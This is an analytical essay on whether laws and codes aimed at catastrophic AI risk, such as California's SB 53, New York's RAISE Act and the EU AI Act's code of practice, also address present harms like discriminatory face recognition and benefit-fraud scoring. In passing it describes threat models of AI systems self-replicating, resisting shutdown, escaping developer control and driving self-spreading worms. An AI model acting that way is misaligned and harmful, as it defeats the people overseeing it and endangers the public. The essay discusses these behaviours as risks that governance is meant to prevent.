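# Whether governance tools built for catastrophic AI risk also reduce present AI harms

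## The claim that the same tools serve both agendas, and the case against it

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Two groups have pressed for more of it because they worry about different harms. The typical case for the first group is a police officer who arrests the wrong person because face-recognition software misidentified someone in a camera image. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, lists wrongful arrest and detention among the results of such errors and cites studies that found racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition products. The second group typically has in mind a pandemic caused by someone with little training who used a very capable model to produce a dangerous pathogen. No such pandemic has happened, and the concern is based on tests of current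 models and forecasts about future ones.

The wrongful arrest is a present harm, meaning an injury or rights violation that AI systems already cause, such as discriminatory decisions, unlawful surveillance and sexualised fake images. The pandemic is a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or very large damage from AI. Different people can prevent each. A developer is an organisation that trains a model and releases or sells it, while a deployer is one that uses a system on people, such as an employer, a police force or a benefits agency. In the wrongful arrest, the deployer bought the software, ran the search and sent out the officers. In the pandemic there may be no deployer, only a user with bad intentions, so proposals to prevent it mostly put duties on the developer.

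Recent laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk cover only some developers. California's SB 53, for instance, applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Police facial recognition software falls far below that threshold. Some advocates nevertheless hold that the tools used in such laws and proposals (incident reports, disclosure duties, outside audits, whistleblower protection, liability) also protect people from today's harms. Critics answer that safeguards for the largest models do not cover the settings where most of the injuries occur.

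### The case for common ground

*Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page paper published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, is the shortest statement of common ground. The Center, a non-profit that works on societal-scale risks, endorsed three proposals that others had made for other reasons. Two came from the AI Now Institute, a research group known for criticizing the AI industry. AI Now wanted developers of general-purpose models to be legally liable, because they could otherwise use a standard disclaimer to shift responsibility to customers with less money and less access to the system. The Center agreed that liability could help people injured by biased or false outputs, and said it would give developers a reason to think about safety early.

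AI Now also wanted regulators to examine how developers build systems, including how they choose training data. The Center expected this scrutiny to reduce bias. It might also prevent harm from goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards an objective they didn't intend, and slow research that the Center considers dangerously fast. The third proposal, human oversight, came from the draft EU AI Act. A person who can override a system can correct a biased decision and, the Center argues, can also disable a hazardous system before it does damage.

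The Center argued that tools for present harms would also help against catastrophe. It does not follow that tools built for catastrophe would reduce present harms, which is the claim in dispute. A liability rule for every AI system that injures someone would apply to the largest models, but a rule for only the largest models would leave out every other system. Human oversight is a further difficulty because the term covers both reviewing a benefits decision and shutting down a system that its operators no longer control. These tasks require different skills and probably different people.

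Arnold and Toner (2024), both of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a fuller version of the case in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. They described a feud between camps they called "doomers" and "ethicists". In their account, the ethicists regard existential fears as hype, or as a trick companies use to distract from the harm their products do, while many doomers regard existing harms as trivial next to the catastrophe they expect. Arnold and Toner thought both camps could support the same measures for different reasons.

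Arnold and Toner start with regulators, who cannot control any AI risk without competent staff and money, so both agendas gain from better public salaries and faster hiring. Both also gain from a better science of measurement. Without standard metrics, companies can choose the ones that make their products look good, and "red teamers", who probe a system for bad behaviour, rarely produce results that others can reproduce. Independent auditors could then apply the better tests. Arnold and Toner suggested that federal agencies require an auditor's certificate for at least some of the AI systems they buy, and that a public body supervise the auditors, as one already does for the accounting firms that audit listed companies. They wanted a government-backed public system for tracking incidents, with powers of investigation, to replace the lists that volunteers compile. They also wanted companies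 to disclose training data, internal test results and risk management practices, and lawmakers to decide who is liable when AI causes damage.

Most of these proposals are broader than a law for frontier models. Arnold and Toner would have put the disclosure duty on companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety, and they named frontier models as one example. Software that ranks job applicants fits that description but falls far short of 10^26 operations. A legislature can therefore adopt a tool from the list and drop the breadth that made it attractive to the ethicists. The argument for tracking incidents also assumes that today's failures foreshadow those of later models, because later models will be larger versions of today's or will share features with them. If so, lessons from present harms apply to future ones, but it doesn't follow that lessons about future harms apply to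 present ones. Public expertise and measurement look more promising here, since an official who has learned to test a large model could probably learn to test a hiring tool, if the agency's remit allows it.

Academics had tried to bring the two camps together before the lobbying began in earnest. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the division a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between the two sets of concerns. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, 2020) showed that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine several separate questions: how advanced the systems are, how soon the effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. *Bridging the gap* (Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, 2021) borrowed from legal theory the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which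 people agree on a policy without agreeing on why they want it. Arnold and Toner's article reads like an application of that idea. But people's reasons for wanting a rule affect what they want it to cover. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic will want a law that applies once a system reaches a dangerous level of capability, while someone who fears wrongful arrest will want one that applies when a police force starts using the system, so they can both support audits and still want different companies audited.

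### The human-rights critique

The critics' argument begins with where harm arises. *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, written by human rights advocates and published in Just Security, cites face recognition in public places and welfare systems that have threatened people's access to essential services. In such cases, much depends on what the institution does with the output. ARTICLE 19 reports the same reasoning from campaigners against automated risk assessment in migration, who object both to the technology itself and to how it works inside institutions with particular histories.

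Campaigners have also warned that objections to face recognition should not rest on error rates. Some people it misidentifies are wrongly jailed, but fixing the errors gives police a better tool for tracking everyone. A developer can therefore pass every accuracy test without reducing the harm from surveillance. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough.

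The critics then turn to existing law. The two main UN human rights covenants protect privacy, equality and freedom of assembly, among other rights. A state that restricts such a right needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. These conditions apply whatever the size of the model, so a police force that films a demonstration and identifies the marchers must meet them however much its software cost to develop. On this view, legislators should enforce the law they have, and a new regime that applies only above a compute threshold is at best irrelevant.

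This argument is strong on which rules apply but weaker on how to enforce them. The covenants bind states, while the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which cover companies, are not a treaty. People also cannot contest a system they have never heard of, and ARTICLE 19 found that civil society groups from the United Kingdom to India often learn of a deployment afterwards, sometimes from a newspaper. The advocates in Just Security in fact ask for mandatory transparency, liability, impact assessments and oversight bodies, much of which is also on Arnold and Toner's list. The two sides disagree about whom the duties should bind and who should write them.

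The critique is also political. The advocates argue that talk of existential risk repeats the industry's own account of itself, that many signatories of the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI training had built the systems in question, and that the debate leaves out the groups AI affects most heavily, such as migrants, disabled people and racialised communities. If the companies' experts decide which dangers count, the resulting law will cover the dangers those experts study, and a company can comply with it while selling surveillance software.

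The argument shows who influences the definition, which matters, but not that the danger is unreal. The companies' interests also don't line up as neatly as it suggests. Arnold and Toner quote a technology executive who opposed regulation before "meaningful harm" was actually happening, and describe an investor's manifesto that put existential risk and tech ethics under one heading, "The Enemy". Experiments can test whether warnings of catastrophe draw public attention away from present harms, which neither camp's rhetoric can settle.

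### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an international campaign, is a current example of the dispute. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, with robust enforcement. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with over 200 prominent supporters according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* (2025). Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. It now has more than 300 signatories, including Kate Crawford, a scholar critical of the industry, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The presence of company staff will not reassure anyone who worries about companies defining the danger.

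The organisers give examples of two kinds of prohibition. Some cover uses of AI, such as social scoring, mass surveillance, lethal weapons without meaningful human control, the delegation of nuclear launch decisions and the generation of child sexual abuse material. Others cover the behaviour of systems, such as replicating without human authorisation, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction or continuing to run when humans try to shut them down. Much of the argument about present harms depends on this distinction, because a ban on social scoring binds the government that keeps the scores, whatever the size of the model it uses, while a ban on self-replication binds developers and covers only systems capable of it. The campaign does not endorse any of its examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

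The organisers' published questions and answers have no entry on the charge that the campaign neglects present harms, but they contain material for a reply. The Call names systematic human rights violations among the risks. To support the ban on mass surveillance and social scoring, the organisers cite a UNESCO recommendation that all 193 member states adopted in 2021. They also count as progress Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance from a contract with the US military.

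But they report that the same six subjects came up in all six workshops that followed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Children's safety includes a present harm by any definition. Surveillance and discrimination are not on the list, and discrimination is also missing from the campaign's example prohibitions. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which took up the Call for national legislators, names four main areas of concern, and neither surveillance nor discrimination is one of them.

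The evidence from one of the six workshops is more mixed. At the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law in London on 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in a closed session. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists human rights and justice as the last of seven domains from that session. In this domain, participants discussed predictive policing, biometric surveillance, and automated decisions on welfare, asylum and criminal sentences. They proposed a ban on profiling people for their political beliefs and a right to contest any AI-driven decision that materially affects a person's life. These ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

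Workshop participants did raise present harms, but the organisers left those harms out when they looked for what every workshop had in common. This may be hard to avoid in a campaign that describes red lines as the lowest common denominator among states, because some of those states run the surveillance in question. Participants in London named non-democratic governments as a limit on red lines based on human rights.

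The session also linked red lines to incident reporting, since governments can use records of what has gone wrong to identify where a new prohibition is needed. How much this helps with present harms depends on whether the records cover them. A register of wrongful arrests could support a ban on the police practice behind them, but a register of near misses at AI laboratories could not.

As of late 2026, senior officials have expressed sympathy for the campaign, but it has not secured an agreement. The organisers had hoped that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, would define red lines. Global Partners Digital went to seek bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls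 on AI at the opening. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The next Dialogue is in May 2027.

Two weeks after Türk's appeal, 22 political leaders endorsed a non-binding statement that asks for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China and Britain did not endorse it. Because the statement concerns frontier models, the diplomatic momentum is behind the half of the campaign that binds developers. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral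 framework for AI risks within a year. That timetable ends almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

### Direct coverage, spillover or neither

Both camps tend to argue about whole agendas, where each can find examples that support its view. The claim is easier to check for one tool and one harm at a time, starting with what triggers the legal duty, who must act and who learns something as a result. A tool gives direct coverage of a present harm when its legal trigger includes that harm. It helps by spillover when the trigger doesn't include the harm but the tool produces information, skills or institutions that help against it, though some tools provide neither kind of help.

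A law requiring police forces to test face-recognition software before they use it would directly cover the wrongful arrest. A law requiring frontier developers to report dangerous incidents would not, because the software is not a frontier model and the police force is not a developer. The reporting law could still help by spillover, but only through an identifiable mechanism. For example, the agency that receives the reports might hire engineers who later examine police software, or publish test methods that a defence lawyer's expert can use in court. If the agency keeps the reports confidential and has no authority over the police, the reporting law does not help the arrested man.

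## Legal thresholds and the ordinary models below them

Three American states have passed laws for frontier models, and they use almost the same tests to decide who has duties. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three as a common model for state regulation. Under each law, the amount of computation used to train a model determines whether its developer has any duties, and the developer's revenue determines how many. Most of these duties concern only dangers that meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act also uses computation as a test, but it has no revenue test and no minimum number of casualties.

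| Law | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the fullest duties | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the fullest duties | As in California |
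| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the fullest duties | As in California |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption | No test | No fixed number |

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any further training the developer does through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

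SB 53's threshold applies only to foundation models, which the law defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only scores benefit claims for fraud doesn't meet this definition, so the law would not cover it even if legislators lowered the threshold from 10^26 to zero.

The duties also apply only to frontier developers. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. A benefits agency that pays to use a frontier model to draft refusal letters is not a frontier developer. On the most natural reading, neither is a software company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a little computing power of its own.

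New York's original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after the legislature agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments, which bring the act into line with California's, on 27 March 2026. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no cost test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

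The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, uses the same compute threshold and definition of a foundation model. Most of its duties begin in January 2028. According to the National Law Review, the act probably covers only a handful of developers today, though more could meet the threshold as computing becomes cheaper and models grow.

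The EU threshold is ten times lower and less rigid. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. This gives the Commission some room to correct for a poorly chosen threshold. That flexibility doesn't help with the fraud model, which is not a general-purpose model either.

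### How far below the line an ordinary model falls

Suppose a benefits agency wants to estimate how likely each claim is to be fraudulent. It has records of one million past claims and 200 facts about each, such as the claimant's income, household size and recent changes of address. These numbers are assumptions, but very different ones would lead to the same conclusion.

One of the simplest suitable methods is logistic regression. The model gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. During training, the computer goes through the claims again and again and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. For each claim it needs about 400 operations to calculate the score, one multiplication and one addition for each of the 200 facts, and about 400 more to work out the adjustment. With 100 passes through the data, the total is:

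1,000,000 claims × 800 operations × 100 passes = 8 × 10^10 operations

The legal threshold is more than a quadrillion times higher.

An agency might prefer a boosted-tree model, which is often more accurate. This is a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors that remain after the ones before it. Assume 1,000 trees, each with six levels of yes-or-no questions. To choose the questions at each level, the computer makes about two additions for every fact in every claim:

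1,000,000 claims × 200 facts × 2 operations × 6 levels × 1,000 trees = 2.4 × 10^12 operations

That is about one 40-trillionth of the frontier threshold of 10^26. A laptop that performs 100 billion useful operations a second would finish in 24 seconds, but would need about 32 million years to reach the frontier threshold.

The result would hold even if these assumptions were far off. If the agency had 100 million claims with 2,000 facts about each, and retrained the model 1,000 times to find the best settings, the total would rise a millionfold to 2.4 × 10^18, and the threshold would still be about 40 million times higher. Yet the agency could use the model on everyone in the country who claims a benefit. The number of people the model can harm depends on how many claims the agency runs through it and what officials do with the scores, and neither affects the training compute.

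### Developer revenue

A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

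This revenue test reflects whether a company can afford compliance more than how dangerous its models are. SB 53's opening findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A well-funded start-up could train a model with more than 10^26 operations before earning much revenue, and it would have the lighter duties even if its model were as capable as a larger rival's. A surveillance company with billions of dollars in sales, meanwhile, has no duties under these laws unless it also trains a frontier model.

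The $500 million figure was also a concession, so the thresholds should not be read as a scientific estimate of where danger begins. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature acts.

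### Size of harm

The definition of catastrophic risk receives less attention than the compute threshold, but it excludes at least as much. In all three states it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

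- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A risk also doesn't count if it comes from lawful activity by the federal government or from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Harm that a frontier model causes together with other software doesn't count if the model's contribution wasn't material. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

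If the benefits agency's model wrongly cut off 20,000 people who each lost $3,000, the total would be $60 million, or 6 percent of the statutes' $1 billion threshold. With 400,000 people, the total would be $1.2 billion, which exceeds the threshold, but the case would still almost certainly fail. The agency decided each claim separately, perhaps over several years, so its decisions are hard to describe as a single incident. A court might treat one faulty model as one incident, but a bad fraud score is not help with a weapon or an escape from human control, and it doesn't resemble any of the listed crimes. Other harms, such as a night in a cell after a false face-recognition match or a job application rejected by a biased program, don't count toward the total at all because they usually involve neither serious injury nor property damage.

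If the agency replaced its boosted trees with a frontier model from one of the largest companies, the system would pass the compute test and the developer would pass the revenue test, but the 400,000 wrongful decisions would still be outside the definition of catastrophic risk for the same reasons. Agencies and employers may well move from small purpose-built models to large general ones. If they do, more of the systems behind present harms will be frontier models, but the harms themselves will still not be catastrophic risks.

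Even deaths can fall outside the definition. If 60 people killed themselves over a year after separate conversations with the same frontier chatbot, the total would exceed 50, but there would be no single incident, and encouraging suicide in a conversation is not obviously any of the listed acts. The separate definition of a critical safety incident, which governs reporting, has a lower threshold in places, since one death from a loss of control is enough. But it wouldn't cover these deaths either unless the developer had lost control of the model.

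In its analysis for California's legislators, the Assembly committee listed bias, deepfakes and privacy violations among the risks that had already had real-world effects, and described loss of control as a matter of continuing scientific debate. The legislature wrote its definition around the second kind of risk. That choice is defensible because a society can learn from repeated small harms and correct its course, but may not get the chance after a single enormous one. This reasoning is less comforting to the people who suffer the small harms, and it depends on someone keeping track of those harms.

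### Compute as a proxy for danger

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often overtake larger predecessors because developers find better data and training methods. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. None of this adds to the training compute, which is all the state laws count.

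The growth of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps and act through tools such as a web browser, has made this objection more pressing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a compute threshold cannot account for agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers can drive a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, and that such a worm can change its tactics as it spreads. They also point out that when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, other people can run it where the developer never sees what goes wrong. Their summary of the RAISE Act includes a training-cost test and a requirement for regular audits, both dropped from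 the final text, but their objection to the compute threshold applies equally to the amended act.

The worm is a problem for the thresholds because cyberattacks are among the dangers the state laws are meant to prevent. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

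Matias and Zhang would replace compute with criteria based on autonomy, deployment context and tool use, which are not equally useful for present harms. A fraud-detection model has no tools and very little autonomy, since it only produces a number for an official or another program to act on. A rule based on autonomy or tool use would therefore miss it, as a compute threshold does. Only a rule based on deployment context would cover it, because the danger comes from a benefits agency using the model to decide who gets paid.

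Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this. A threshold is useful because a developer can apply it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, which is why the state laws cover a company that only intends to use enough computing power. The most capable models at any given time have generally been the ones that took the most computation to train, as the Assembly committee's analysis notes. Crossing 10^26 operations is also only a first step, after which a large developer must set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test the model against them and describe what it will do about the results. The compute threshold exempts nearly all other developers from this work. It may still be worth having even if it misses a few dangerous small models, although the case for it weakens as small models improve.

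This defence works for catastrophic risk but isn't meant to cover other harms. Shortly after SB 53 passed, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, that people were nervous about more than "the catastrophic risk that our legislation dealt with" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said they also worried about algorithmic discrimination, rapid job loss and chatbots that try to persuade children to kill themselves. He called SB 53 largely a transparency law, in contrast to SB 1047, his earlier bill, which would have exposed developers to liability and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

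The law's author agrees with the critics about what it leaves out, but not about whether that is a fault. If other laws deal with discrimination, a law limited to catastrophe does no harm by omitting it, and both New York and Illinois provide that their duties add to any that exist under other law. But this argument depends on how good those other laws are. The EU AI Act has a separate category of high-risk systems, defined by use, which includes systems that help public authorities decide who receives benefits. In the United States, the National Law Review contrasts the three frontier laws with the act that Colorado passed in 2024. As signed, that act put duties on both developers and deployers of systems used in important decisions about employment, housing, credit, insurance and education. It had no compute threshold, so it could cover a hiring model that took 24 seconds to train. By October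 2025 Colorado had not put the act into practice, and Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, spoke of delays and a near-complete breakdown over how to implement it.

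## The EU dispute over whether discrimination is a systemic risk

The EU AI Act comes closer than the American frontier laws to requiring developers of the largest models to address discrimination. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the systemic risks their models pose, and the Act's definition of those risks mentions fundamental rights. In 2025 the experts turning that definition into working rules concluded that it mostly doesn't cover discrimination, but the politicians who had negotiated the Act told them they were wrong. If the definition does cover discrimination, as a first reading suggests, a developer whose model discriminated on a large scale would have a legal duty to find out and do something about it.

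### What the Act counts as systemic

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it and then to their customers.

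Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to privacy, and the ways in which models can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them.

Neither provision specifies which risks a developer should test for. The Act left that to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign and use to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. About 1,000 stakeholders took part.

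### Four versions of the list

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Sexualised images made without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Not listed; drafters asked for advice |
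| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human oversight; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination | Compulsory | For consideration |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional | Optional |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic | Same as discrimination |

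The first draft put large-scale discrimination last in its list of systemic risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to that placement and to the narrow wording, and complained that the list left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content (CDT, 2024). The drafters had noticed the last omission and asked readers how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

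The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) folded automated AI research into loss of human oversight and kept discrimination as a systemic risk, describing it more fully. The description covered models that many organisations use in high-stakes automated decisions, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to the products built on them. It excluded intentional misuse. The draft placed privacy infringements, surveillance and non-consensual intimate images in a separate group of "additional risks for consideration". Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, report criticism that this draft had already made large-scale discrimination optional. The text contradicts that criticism, since it includes discrimination among the five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic.

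Assessing discrimination became optional in the third draft, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented as more streamlined than the first two. The draft listed discrimination with risks to privacy, freedom of expression and children in an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Developers would consider these risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, and select one for assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

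This mattered because most of the Code's requirements apply to the risks on a developer's list. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the drafters' note that they had made "risk tiers" mandatory only for the compulsory risks. For each of those risks, a developer had to define in advance a tier, or level of danger, that it would regard as unacceptable. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) compared these tiers to red lines that a developer sets for itself. CDT also pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified, so a developer that left discrimination off its list would face no outside test for it.

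### What the final Code requires

Measure 2.1 of the published *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways a risk can get onto a developer's list.

Four "specified systemic risks" are on it automatically. They are risks from:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
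- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Discrimination appears here only indirectly, in the description of manipulation, which mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics (the legal term for attributes such as sex and ethnic origin).

All other risks must go through a process that starts with the developer "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". The developer bases this list on five types of risk, one of which is "Risks to fundamental rights". The Code also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon when compiling the list of risks", including risks to non-discrimination and privacy, and risks from non-consensual intimate images. The word "will" makes this a commitment, so signatories cannot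 ignore discrimination altogether, which the third draft came close to allowing.

The developer next analyses each candidate risk against three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, which the Code takes from Article 3(65). The first is that "The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities". The developer must assess discrimination further only if it decides that discrimination by its model meets this test. It must then work out scenarios, run evaluations, estimate the risk, judge whether it is acceptable and, if not, reduce it, all before the model goes on the market.

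Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because, as they read it, the Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. That is true once a developer has identified a risk as systemic. But developers must treat the four specified risks as systemic and can decide for themselves whether discrimination is, so much of the hierarchy remains in practice. Torchio and Goodger also want a future revision to add discrimination to the list of specified risks.

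They also note that developers must document the process and publish summaries of their findings. If a company rules out discrimination as a systemic risk, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should therefore be able to see that decision and ask for the reasons. This allows some oversight, but an official who wanted to challenge the decision would have to argue about what "specific" means.

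### Why the drafters narrowed the list

The drafters' main reason was the wording of the Act. In a statement accompanying the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say the core of the Act's definition is that a systemic risk is specific to frontier capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it. They also asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that these duties apply only to such risks.

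On that reading, discrimination is an awkward fit. A hiring model far below the frontier can discriminate, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily discriminate more. By contrast, a weak model can't give expert help with a pathogen.

The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious but also wrote that these were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They had in mind the Act's chapters on AI systems, EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies. A related argument was that harm to rights arises more clearly in a finished system than in a model. An employer using hiring software decides which applicants it ranks, what counts as a good score and whether anyone checks the result. The developer of the underlying model sees none of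 this. But by testing the model itself, the developer can learn a good deal about whether it will help someone make a weapon.

The drafters also had a practical motive, according to an explanation quoted in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Those frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risk. The signatories objected that only one of them set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse content in any meaningful way, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. Their objection is a concrete example of the human-rights critics' worry about companies deciding what counts as a danger.

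### The replies

The Act's negotiators wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models the stricter rules cover with the question of which risks developers must assess. The Act uses capabilities to decide which models are covered, and it also allows the Commission to designate a model because of its size and reach. In their view, once those rules apply to a model, its developer must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including risks to rights, whether or not they come from frontier capabilities.

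CDT similarly argued that a company may build dozens of products on one large model, and any bias in the model can appear in all of them. It also argued that some discrimination does grow with capability, citing research in which larger models handled African-American English better than smaller ones but showed more bias against it.

CDT's most useful contribution was to work through the other laws one by one. Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model and finds that it ranks women lower. The AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk systems, so the company must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing adequate technical information. If the bias comes from the training of the underlying model, the company can change its instructions to the model or add checks, but it can't retrain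 the model. The Act's rules on examining training data for bias wouldn't apply to the model developer unless it was also the provider of the hiring tool. Under the third draft, the developer had to record what it did to detect bias in its data but did not have to tell the software company.

If the same model powered a product outside the high-risk categories, the system rules might not apply. Other laws also left gaps. Data protection authorities were still deciding case by case how their rules apply to models. The DSA requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, and the Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment.

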